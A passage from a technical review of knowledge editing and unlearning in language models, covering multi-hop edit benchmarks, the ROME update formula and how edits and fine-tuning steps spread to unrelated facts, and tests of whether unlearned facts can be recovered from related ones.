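The gap also appears when the new fact is only in the prompt and the weights are unchanged. GPT-3's accuracy on logical generalisation was 69.0% for random facts and 31.0% for popular ones, so something other than the spread of weight changes must contribute. The popular questions may be harder, or models may be less likely to contradict facts they have seen often. The comparison also mixes different kinds of question, because GPT-J had the necessary knowledge for 76% of the popular questions but only 34% of the random ones.

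### MQuAKE and questions with several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, focused on questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the model should change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" They sampled chains from Wikidata and kept those for which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. They then had a language model write three versions of each question, and counted a correct answer to any of them as a success.

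The main dataset changes between one and four facts in each chain to invented ones. Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the 3,000 test questions. After MEMIT edits, it could recall 96.2% of the new facts, and for 91.3% of the questions it could recall every fact in the chain, but it correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions. It answered 7.4% correctly after ROME edits and 8.0% after MEND edits. These figures come from a version of the test set that Zhong and colleagues corrected in September 2024.

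Before the edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains but couldn't reliably combine them, scoring only 40.5%. Editing is therefore responsible for only part of the failure. Prompting the model to write out its steps raised the score after ROME edits to 19.9%. Once the model has written down the intermediate answer, it can begin the next step from that text instead of an internal representation.

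Zhong and colleagues used this to build MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the edits in a searchable list. The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in turn and checks whether an edit in the list contradicts the answer. With GPT-J, MeLLo reached 38.9% when the list held the edits for one question, but only 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000.

### What later methods reach

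By 2026, the best results still came from methods that keep new facts outside the weights. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) collects facts near the edit from an external knowledge graph and adds related facts drawn from the language model. The model then writes a rule for which of these facts to update, remove or add, an approach inspired by the rule mining in *ChainEdit*. A small planning model, trained on the output of a larger one, splits each question into steps. For each step, the system searches the updated graph for the answer and also queries the language model with the edited fact in its prompt.

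The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. AlphaEdit changes the model's weights while trying to protect its existing knowledge. DecKER was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Method | Changes weights? | MQuAKE, invented edits | RippleEdits, popular | RippleEdits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | yes | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| AlphaEdit | yes | 7.4 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
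| MeLLo | no | 11.6 | 26.2 | 33.5 |
| DecKER | no | 58.2 | 46.8 | 45.9 |
| EchoEdit | no | 68.6 | 53.1 | 53.7 |

Shi and colleagues combined the criteria into a score of their own, so their RippleEdits results are not comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. But the gap within the table is wide, and the weight-editing methods did no better on MQuAKE than they had on GPT-J three years earlier.

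Without the graph, EchoEdit's score on the invented edits fell from 68.6% to 32.8%, so its success with the graph does not mean that the model has integrated the new fact. The graph may contain many of the facts that the questions require, since the paper's diagram shows Wikidata as its source and both benchmarks also took their facts from Wikidata. The method is useful for getting correct answers, but its results provide little evidence of how facts depend on each other inside the model.

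MQuAKE's second dataset, which covers real-world changes between April 2021 and April 2023, is an even weaker test for recent models. EchoEdit scored 89.4% on it with Llama-3.1-8B, but that model came out after the changes and may have learned many of them in training. Zhong and colleagues excluded Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, from this test for the same reason.

A correct final answer can also come from incorrect steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter score, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. EchoEdit had a smaller gap between the ordinary and strict scores than the methods it was compared with. The strict score works only for methods that write out their steps, so it can't test whether an edited model takes the same steps internally.

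### How a model answers a question in two steps

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied those internal steps in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this prompt, the model has to get from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon, and from him to Yoko Ono. The team generated 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

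They first removed questions that a model could answer without the intermediate step, because editing the first fact might well leave those answers unchanged. If a model still produced "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out either the song or the word "performer", they dropped the question. This removed about 10–14% of the prompts, depending on the model.

For the remaining questions, Biran and colleagues copied the activation at the end of "Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model generate a description of whichever entity the activation represents. In 41–78% of cases, the model's output included the intermediate entity. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions it answered correctly, the intermediate entity first appeared at about layer 8 on average. The final answer first appeared at about layer 17, on the last token of the prompt. The intermediate entity also appeared before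 the final answer in the other models.

They tested whether the answer depended on information about the song by stopping the last token from attending to the end of "Imagine" over seven layers at a time. If the answer changed, necessary information was passing between the two tokens at those layers. They combined this test with two ways of reading activations and detected a transfer in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

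This order suggests why a model can store both facts and still fail. If it identifies John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this by taking an activation from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier one and running the model from there. They tried many pairs of layers, and for 32–66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one pair produced the right answer. That range is an upper limit because any success counted. Direct evidence that the model identifies the intermediate entity later when it fails is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the entity appeared about three layers later in failed cases, but in two of the other models it appeared slightly earlier.

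### Why one edit may not serve both steps

The equation for a ROME edit helps to explain why the order matters. Inside a feed-forward layer, a matrix *W* turns an input vector *k* into an output *Wk*. ROME records the input *k*\* at the last token of the subject, and finds an output *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer. From the update that He, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, it follows that the edited layer turns any input *k* into

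$$\hat{W}k = Wk + a(k)\,(v^*-Wk^*),\qquad a(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}.$$

The matrix *C* describes how inputs to the layer usually vary. When the input is *k*\*, *a*(*k*) is 1 and the layer produces the new output. At 0.5 the layer adds half the correction, and at 0 the edit has no effect. The edit therefore works only if the layer receives an input similar to the one for the original subject.

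*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The second question doesn't name Spain, and the model may not identify the country until after the edited layer.

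Zhang and colleagues tested this account on GPT-J. On two-step questions, the signal for the intermediate entity at the last token peaked in layers 15–17, and the signal for the final answer peaked in layers 21–24. They then altered the activation at the last token to suppress the intermediate entity. In layers 17–19, this clearly lowered the probability of the right answer, but suppressing an unrelated word did not. A similar test on feed-forward layers pointed to layers 17–21. When the question named the subject directly, the answer hardly depended on the subject's representation at the last token.

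They next divided two-step questions by whether the edited fact came first or second. After edits with PMET, a method related to ROME that edits the earlier layers, the model correctly answered 64.29% of the questions when the edited fact came first and 2.93% when it came second. The unedited model's scores for the two groups were much closer, at 50.62% and 41.72%.

The RippleEdits scores do not show such a sharp divide. After ROME edits, LLaMA did better on the random facts when the edited fact came second. The scoring might explain some of this. Cohen and colleagues accepted an answer if the right name appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens, so a model could write down the intermediate entity and then continue from it.

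He and colleagues varied the depth of the edit directly, using ROME to edit GPT-J and two-step questions from MQuAKE to test it. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Edited layers | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

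Early edits were better for the first step and late edits for the second, even though late edits carried over less well to new wordings of the edited fact itself. He et al. found that the cosine similarity between a subject's input vectors under two wordings fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. This likely explains the weakness, since a late edit is less likely to take effect when the wording changes.

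### Editing in more than one place

Copying the edit into six layers roughly doubled the average score, but on CounterFact the share of similar facts that the model still got right fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became much more repetitive. The model also sometimes gave the new answer to questions that involved it but had a different answer. For example, a model edited to say that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower might answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When the edited fact came first and the edit covered six layers, ignoring these misplaced answers would have raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 52, compared with an increase from 121 to 125 in the unedited model.

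Zhang and colleagues proposed a more selective remedy called IFMET. It makes the usual edit in the earlier layers, then edits deeper layers using a two-step prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE questions where the edited fact was the last reasoning step, accuracy rose from 6.52% to 33.38%.

The improvement depended on both the layer and the prompt. In a smaller test, PMET alone scored 15.94%. Adding an edit to the deeper layers with an ordinary one-step prompt gave 17.69%, and adding one to the earlier layers with a two-step prompt gave 15.07%. Editing the deeper layers with the two-step prompt gave 28.38%. This fits the idea that the model recalls a fact in different layers when it needs the fact for the second step of a question. However, Zhang and colleagues built the two-step prompts from MQuAKE's triples, so the gain might be smaller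 for chains unlike those used in the edit. Training on documents that discuss a fact in many contexts might also prepare a model to recall it in either step.

### Messi's league and country of residence

Suppose ROME changes Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in an early layer, and the model now names the new team when asked. To say which league he plays in, it has to recognise Messi, retrieve Inter Miami, and then retrieve Major League Soccer as that team's league. This can go wrong in several places:

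1. The wording of the question may produce a different activation for Messi, so the edit has little effect and the model retrieves the old team.
2. The model may retrieve Inter Miami too late to find its league in the remaining layers, or may never have learned which league the team belongs to.
3. The edit may be so strong that the model answers "Inter Miami" when asked for the league.
4. The model may have memorised that Messi plays in the French league, and answer without using his team at all.

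If the answer is wrong only because the new team's representation appears at too late a layer, inserting it at an earlier layer might correct the answer. This would not work if the model had memorised the league.

An edit can also fail when the model needs the edited fact for a later step of a question. For example, after an edit changes Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain, a model asked which team Argentina's captain plays for must first work out that the captain is Messi. If it does so in a layer after the edited one, it may still answer "Paris Saint-Germain", even though it gives the new team whenever the question names Messi.

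The edit is less certain to change the model's answer about his country of residence, because the question doesn't mention football. The model might infer the country from his team, in which case the answer could change to the United States. But it might equally have memorised that he lives in France, and then the question wouldn't prompt it to use his team. "France" wouldn't be a logical error either, since a player can live in one country and play in another. Anyone who wants the model to answer "the United States" would do better to edit his country of residence as well.

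## Why does an edit change facts that do not follow from it?

An edit that gives Lionel Messi a new team may fail to change his league but change another footballer's team, which doesn't follow from the edit. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for both players. The size of the unintended change depends on how similar the model's activations are for the two. For ROME, which rewrites a single matrix, a derivation gives the exact change in the edited layer's output. A similar derivation gives the approximate effect of a small step of ordinary training.

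### A matrix as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, *W*. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a store. The vector *k* that reaches *W* is a key, and the output *Wk* is the value that the layer adds to the running state. At the last token of "Rome", the key represents the city and the value carries stored information about it.

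Let the columns of *K* be the keys of the facts already in the store, and the columns of *V* their values. The *W* that stores them best has the smallest squared error between *WK* and *V*, which means that *WKKᵀ* = *VKᵀ*. ROME looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that keeps this error as small as possible but also satisfies *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*. Here *k*\* is the key of the edited subject, and *v*\* is a value that makes the model give the new answer. The extra condition adds one term to the equation:

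$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{*\top}$$

The vector Λ has whatever size and direction the new fact requires. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing *C* for *KKᵀ* gives

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^{*})^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^{*}-Wk^{*}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}}.$$

The value of Λ comes from substituting *Ŵ* into *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*. *C* is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys. Nobody can list every key a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by any other key *k* then shows what the edit does to another fact:

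$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v^{*}-Wk^{*})\;\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}}$$

The first part, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, is the correction the edit makes for its own subject. The fraction is *a*(*k*) from the previous section, called the "spread factor" here. Every key receives the same correction, multiplied by its own spread factor. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes the ROME update as a column vector times a row vector. The column sets the direction of the correction, and the row determines how much of it each key receives.

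### A worked example

Suppose that keys have only two numbers, and that *k*\* = (0.8, 0.6) and *k* = (0.6, 0.8). If *C* is the identity matrix, the spread factor is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.6+0.6\times0.8}{0.8^2+0.6^2}=0.96,$$

so the other fact receives almost the whole correction. Now let *C* = diag(1, 4), so that the second number varies more than the first across the stored keys. Inverting *C* divides the second number's contribution by 4:

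$$\frac{0.48+0.48/4}{0.64+0.36/4}=\frac{0.60}{0.73}\approx0.82$$

ROME relies more on the first number here, because changing how the layer treats the second would disturb more stored facts. The first number is larger in *k*\* than in *k*, so the spread falls. With *C* = diag(4, 1), ROME relies more on the second number and the spread rises to a factor of 0.60/0.52, or about 1.15, so the output for the unedited fact changes more than the output for the edited one.

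The second row of the table adds a key at right angles to *k*\*.

| Key *k* | *C* = identity | *C* = diag(1, 4) | *C* = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.49 | −0.69 |

This second key has zero cosine similarity with *k*\*, yet it can still receive half the correction, or a large part of it in the opposite direction. Cosine similarity between keys is therefore only a rough guide to how a ROME edit spreads.

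An example with two-number keys also exaggerates the spread, because keys in a real layer have thousands of numbers and two random ones have much less in common. If *C* is the average of *kkᵀ* over the sampled keys, the mean squared spread factor over those keys is exactly 1/(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*). The denominator averages *d*, the number of entries in a key, so the mean squared factor is about 1/*d* for a typical subject. With several thousand entries, most facts should receive around 1% of the correction. This fits a test by Meng and colleagues on the question-answering dataset zsRE, in which GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of randomly chosen unrelated questions correctly both before and after ROME edits. They warn that this test is not sensitive, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects and a random sample rarely includes any.

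An edit should spread further when *k*\* lies in directions in which many other keys also vary, because the mean squared factor is then larger and the correction itself may be too. Like a hub's number of connections, this factor measures entanglement, not causal centrality. For example, Milan's key may resemble Rome's more closely than the Colosseum's does. An edit that moves Rome to France could then also move Milan there while leaving the Colosseum in Italy.

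### Other facts about the same subject

Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so in "Rome is a city in the country of", the activation at "Rome" cannot depend on the words after it. The key there identifies the subject but not the relation. ROME computes *k*\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end in its name. A question about who founded Rome therefore produces nearly the same key as one about its country. The spread factor is close to 1, so the question about the founder receives nearly the whole correction.

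Meng and colleagues try to limit this when they choose *v*\*. As they search for a value that produces the new answer, they penalise changes to the model's predictions after "Rome is a". This should help preserve the model's general description of the city, but it does not directly protect any other fact about it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *Relation Also Knows* (AAAI 2025) that the damage can be severe. In their example, when ROME changes the German footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gives answers connected with Britain to questions about his wife and other relationships. In their illustration, the model gives his club as Manchester United instead of Borussia Dortmund.

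To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues added questions to CounterFact about other facts, which the unedited models answered correctly. An edited model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the object inserted by the edit. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL passed 41.1% of the time, GPT-J 48.5% and Llama-2 7B 53.6%. For Reus, a failure would mean that "Britain" had become more probable than his wife's name. One would expect such failures if the layer adds the same correction whatever the question. The test probably understates the damage, because it would miss a change to a wrong answer other than the inserted object, such as from Dortmund to Manchester United.

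The key also explains why a model's response to an unrelated prompt can shift towards an edit's new answer when text related to the edit is added to the prompt. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes this effect from earlier work. If a prompt mentions Rome before asking about another city, the edited layer still adds the correction at "Rome", and later attention layers can carry it to the end of the prompt.

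### Including the relation in the key

Liu and colleagues looked for a place where the key would also contain the relation. They repeated causal tracing, but added noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward outputs at the last of these words recovered 2.23 percentage points of probability, averaged over layers, compared with at most 0.06 anywhere else. This is partly expected because that word also ends the prompt, and the model computes its answer there. A more informative finding is that the words the activation most strongly suggested at that point became increasingly relevant to the relation until about layer 36 of 48.

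Their method, RETS, makes the edit at this token, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL. The key now reflects both subject and relation, but questions about the same relation for different subjects have similar keys, so changing Reus's citizenship could change everyone else's. To prevent this, they collect keys from such questions and add them to *C*, which makes the edit rely less on what those keys have in common. The table gives their scores for GPT-2 XL, as percentages.

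| | Other facts about the subject | Same relation, similar subjects | New wordings of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100 | 78.6 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 41.1 | 76.0 | 96.4 |
| RETS without the added keys | 86.9 | 35.1 | 67.2 |
| RETS | 78.5 | 68.6 | 71.5 |

Moving the edit mostly replaced one kind of spread with another, and the added keys then recovered much of the loss. The full method generalized less well to new wordings than ROME, and the fluency score of its generated text fell from 622.6 to 577.4. Liu and colleagues present it as a better balance, not an improvement on every measure.

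The two-number example shows why protecting some keys can harm others. If *C* starts as the identity and we add nine copies of the key (0.6, 0.8), that key's spread factor falls from 0.96 to 0.56, but the factor for a third key, (1, 0), rises from 0.8 to 1.65. The edit must still produce the full correction for *k*\*, so it relies more on the directions that remain. With thousands of dimensions, an edit has more room to avoid this, which also helps methods such as AlphaEdit that restrict the update to protect existing knowledge.

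### What a small training step does

Fine-tuning changes weights by following the gradient of a loss, a number that is lower when the model gives the desired answer a higher probability. Let *θ* be the model's weights, *L_i* the loss on fact *i*, and *η* the step size. One step on fact *i* changes the weights from *θ* to *θ* − *η*∇*L_i*. For a small step, the loss on another fact *j* changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights:

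$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_j$$

Training on *i* also improves the answer to *j* if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on the answer to *j*.

In a single linear layer with output *Wk*, the gradient has a simple form. Let *e* be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to *W* is then *ekᵀ*, and the inner product splits into two factors:

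$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\,(k_i\cdot k_j)\,(e_i\cdot e_j)$$

The first factor measures how similar the inputs are, and the second measures how similar the error signals are. The training step changes the output for *k_j* by −*η*(*k_i*·*k_j*)*e_i*. Like the ROME formula, this is a fixed correction times the similarity of the keys, but ordinary training has no *C* to reduce interference with existing facts.

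For example, a layer might have two outputs, the scores for "Italy" and "France", which the model turns into probabilities. It gives Italy a probability of 0.9 for both Rome and Milan, and their keys have an inner product of 0.96. Training it to place Rome in France gives the error signal (0.9, −0.9), which is the current probabilities minus the desired ones. For Milan, where Italy is still the right answer, the signal is (−0.1, 0.1). The inner product of the two signals is −0.18, and multiplying it by 0.96 shows that the loss for Milan rises by about 0.17*η*. For a French city with an equally similar key and a probability of 0.9 for France, the signal would be (0.1, −0.1), and the loss would fall by the same amount. A question about Rome's founder could have a very similar key but an error signal at right angles to the first, in which case its loss would barely change.

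Fine-tuning should therefore be most likely to change facts with similar subjects, the same relation and the same original answer. CounterFact tests such facts. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer for 83.0% of them. Fine-tuning one layer on the edit reduced this to 10.3%, while ROME reduced it to 78.9%. They also used MEND, which starts from fine-tuning gradients, to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. ROME left Millikan's field unchanged.

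Like cosine similarity, the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so it cannot show which of two facts the model uses to compute the other. It may still help predict damage. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* compares GradSim, a predictor based on whole gradients, with its own method, which needs only activations from part of a forward pass.

### Where the formulas stop holding

The ROME formula is exact for the output of the edited layer, however large the edit, because earlier layers are unchanged and the edited layer receives the same keys as before. But later layers are not linear and may amplify or suppress the change. The model's answer can therefore stay the same despite a large spread factor, or change despite a small one if two candidates were nearly tied. Methods such as MEMIT change several layers, so every edited layer after the first also receives altered keys.

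When training changes many layers, the inner product of the gradients is a sum over those layers, and each layer's contribution is a sum over every pair of token positions, one from each prompt. Some of these terms may be positive and others negative, so two facts with nearly identical activations in one layer may still have little effect on each other. Comparing activations alone also leaves out the error signals, which depend on every later layer.

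The gradient formula also assumes a small step. In the Milan example, the formula gives a loss increase of 0.017 for a step size of 0.1, close to the actual increase of 0.019. For a step size of 5, it gives 0.86, but the loss actually rises by 6.34 because the model becomes confident that Milan is in France. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and the gradients change after each one. Meng and colleagues tested a version of fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. It preserved 78.6% of the similar facts in GPT-J, but the new answer carried over to only 47.9% of new wordings, compared with 96.6% without the limit.

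*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes side effects to changing the weights too much. Averaged over 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, only 10% of the weights in the edited matrix changed by more than 17.1% of their original value, so most of the change fell on a small part of the matrix. These changes can accumulate over repeated edits. If each of a hundred edits adds 1% of its correction to an unrelated fact, the shifts may cancel out or add up to enough to change the answer.

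### Looking for distant changes

Tests on similar subjects detect damage where researchers expect it. To cover more facts, *The Missing Piece in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measures how edits to GPT-2 XL affect facts throughout a knowledge graph. It distinguishes changes to other facts about the edited entity from "ripple effects in hidden space", which reach seemingly unconnected facts whose representations are close to that of the edited fact. The paper uses "ripple effect" only for damage.

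They extracted 30,319 connected triples from Wiki5m, a graph with about 21 million triples, by following links outwards from entity to entity. They used GPT-4 to turn these into prompts. Each edit replaced a triple's object with another that fitted the relation, and they either clustered the edits in one part of the graph or scattered them at random. They made between 1 and 200 edits with each weight-editing method.

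They measured the damage using perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If an edit raises the perplexity of a true sentence, the model now gives that sentence a lower probability.

Their evaluation method, Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), links triples when the similarity of their vector embeddings exceeds a chosen threshold. They compared this similarity graph with the original knowledge graph, in which triples are close if they share entities. If edits spread through similar representations, perplexity should rise more for near neighbours in the similarity graph than for unconnected triples. The table shows average changes in perplexity for clustered edits.

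| Method and number of edits | Knowledge graph, nearest | Knowledge graph, unconnected | Similarity graph, nearest | Similarity graph, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1 | 5.77 | 10.54 | 10.99 | 8.94 |
| ROME, 1 | −2.20 | 4.69 | 1.05 | −0.96 |
| MEMIT, 1 | 0.32 | −4.10 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| MEMIT, 200 | −0.66 | 2.61 | 1.18 | −0.80 |
| New fact in the prompt, 1 | 2.17 | 232.54 | 6.35 | 2.22 |

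After one ROME edit or 200 MEMIT edits, perplexity rose for facts with no connection to the edit in the knowledge graph and fell slightly for the edit's nearest neighbours. The pattern reversed in the similarity graph, as the hypothesis predicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that similarity in the model's representations matters more than distance in a knowledge graph. But a single MEMIT edit did not produce this pattern, and after one ROME edit, the largest perplexity rise in the similarity graph, 4.05, was for facts three steps away.

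The last row is a reason to interpret these results cautiously. Stating a new fact in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, yet the average perplexity of unconnected facts rose by 232.54. When the prompt stated three new facts, it rose by only 7.22. A few extreme sentences may dominate these averages, and some of the change clearly has nothing to do with shared weights. A rise for facts close to the edit in the knowledge graph is also not necessarily damage, because an edit that places Rome in France should make a model less confident that the Colosseum is in Italy.

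Wang and colleagues also report that the strongest editing method they tested had severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts. It is unclear how this fits with the rest of their analysis. They count a change as significant if it is more than two standard deviations above the mean, describe the changes as roughly normally distributed, and find that only a few facts pass this threshold after a single edit. About 2% of a normal distribution lies above that threshold, so the 16.51% figure presumably reflects a different threshold or many edits.

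Repeated editing has a clearer effect. Between 10 and 50 edits, ROME and MEND raised perplexity steeply, and the models began to repeat words instead of writing coherent sentences. After 50 ROME edits, perplexity on the nearest facts in the knowledge graph had risen by an average of 99 when the edits were clustered and 922 when they were scattered. MEMIT raised the average by at most about 4, even after 200 edits.

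In a separate test, the team made 100 rounds of MEMIT edits and built a network linking the edited entities to those whose facts changed most. As this network grew, it became more like the similarity graph and less like the knowledge graph. But the damage was spread more evenly across entities than we would expect from either graph, so similarity does not fully explain which facts change.

### Repairing the damage with more edits

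Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy, Selective Impact Revision (SIR), which makes an edit, finds the facts whose perplexity has risen most, and uses MEMIT to restore their original answers. They report that this reduced the ripple effect in hidden space by 54.75% compared with the best existing method. In one example, the model completed several similar facts correctly until a single edit corrupted some of them. Repairing the ten most similar facts corrected them again, but repairing only the top five left a corrupted fact outside that group wrong.

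The improvement was uneven. After 200 scattered edits, SIR with five repairs reduced the rise in perplexity for facts unconnected in the knowledge graph from 4.05 to 1.24. But after a single clustered edit, perplexity for the nearest facts in the similarity graph rose by 2.86 with SIR and 0.59 with MEMIT alone. Repairing ten facts instead of five also slightly worsened the overall result, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the complications of making many edits. Each repair is itself an edit that makes its own correction and spreads to other facts. SIR also checks only facts in the knowledge graph, so it cannot repair damage to any others.

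## How far does unlearning spread, and how far should it?

Unlearning can affect related facts just as editing can, but it is less clear which of them should change. If unlearning removes only the answers to the questions that developers test, users may be able to infer the removed knowledge from facts that remain, but removing much more erases harmless knowledge. For example, suppose a model has unlearned which country Rome is in. If it still places the Colosseum in both Rome and Italy, users can infer the answer. Removing the Colosseum's location as well would prevent that inference but make the model less useful to tourists.

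### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a definition of forgetting that goes far enough. Let *K* be the facts a model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removes, and *R* a set of rules, such as "two children of the same parent are siblings". Write Cl for everything that follows from some facts by applying the rules as often as necessary. Unlearning a target fact *k* is deep if

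$$k\notin \mathrm{Cl}_{R}(K\setminus U).$$

Unlearning is superficial if the model no longer has *k* but its remaining facts still imply *k*. The definition doesn't require the model to forget every related fact. In one of the paper's examples, the model keeps the fact that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, because no rule leads from that fact to the target.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the Harry Potter books to illustrate how a model could reconstruct an unlearned fact from related facts. A model may no longer recall that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still recall that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The paper's method, DUMIC, searches for such related facts and uses existing unlearning algorithms to try to prevent the reconstruction.

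Deep unlearning can require many deletions. Ron and Ginny share two parents and five other brothers, and each of these seven people provides a separate way to derive that they are siblings. For instance, Ron is Fred's brother and Fred is Ginny's. Blocking all seven routes takes at least seven deletions, for example by deleting every fact that connects Ron to the rest of his family. If the model knew of only one common relative, a single deletion would be enough. Deep unlearning therefore probably requires the most deletions for well-connected facts, whether or not the model uses those connections to compute its answers.

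Most facts are linked less strictly than family relations. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that correlated information can let a model infer a fact it has unlearned. A model might forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still know that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts make the conclusion likely but don't prove it, because meteorites form craters too. Wei and colleagues also point out that models hold some facts more firmly than others, and that ignoring this can make unlearning look more effective than it is. They propose using a strong language model as a judge that tries to recover the removed fact. The judge presumably already knows that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so the test works only if it can ignore that knowledge.

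Models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately, but a user can ask for each fact and deduce the unlearned one from them. An unlearned model could therefore reveal nothing when asked directly about Ron's sister, and have no internal computation that leads to her, but still give a user the facts needed to work out who she is.

### FaithUn's test of connected facts

In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead study facts that depend on the removed one. They map each question to the triples needed to answer it. Answering "Which continent is Tom Cruise's country in?" requires (Tom Cruise, country, U.S.A.) and (U.S.A., continent, North America). If a model is supposed to unlearn the first triple, it should no longer answer this question. But it should still answer a question about Andy Warhol's country correctly, because that question shares only its answer, U.S.A.,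 with the removed fact.

They call unlearning superficial if the model forgets too little or too much. Let *κ_f* be the triples that underlie the forgotten questions and *κ_j* the triples that underlie another question the model could answer before. The model has forgotten too little if the two sets overlap and it still answers the other question correctly, and too much if they don't overlap and it now answers that question incorrectly.

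The benchmark uses Wikidata facts about 200 famous people. It has 664 basic questions, 1,992 paraphrases, 1,714 two-step questions and 4,671 questions with the same answer but a different subject. Crowd workers checked 800 of the generated questions and found no errors. In the main experiments, models had to forget 5% of the basic questions (33). Another 10% were used to train the models on what to keep, and 70% tested whether they retained facts not seen in training. Training used plain questions, but the tests offered three options. Training stopped once accuracy on the questions to be forgotten fell to 33%, the level of random guessing.

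The score for two-step questions needs some care. If *A_f* is the accuracy on two-step questions that involve forgotten facts, and *A_t* is the accuracy on those that involve facts from the test set, the benchmark reports

$$MA=\frac{(100-A_f)+A_t}{2}=50+\frac{A_t-A_f}{2}.$$

A model gets 50 whenever it does equally well on both groups, even if it has lost both completely. The gap, *A_t* − *A_f*, is more informative, and the table below gives it, calculated from the published scores. The other columns give accuracy in percent for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model.

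| Method | Paraphrases of forgotten facts | Other facts | Facts with the same answer | Two-step gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 | −2.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.0 | 48.9 | 37.2 | −3.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retention | 34.0 | 77.6 | 66.5 | 6.4 |
| DPO, refusal | 41.8 | 69.0 | 63.6 | −0.7 |
| DPO, random answer | 37.0 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 5.8 |
| NPO | 38.7 | 60.8 | 52.8 | −1.0 |
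| RMU | 46.1 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 6.1 |
| KLUE | 36.7 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 16.3 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the right answer less probable. The version with retention also trains the model on facts it should keep. The two DPO methods teach the model to prefer a refusal or a random answer to the right one, while NPO only pushes it away from the right answer. RMU disrupts the model's activations on material it should forget and tries to preserve them on other material. Yang and colleagues propose KLUE.

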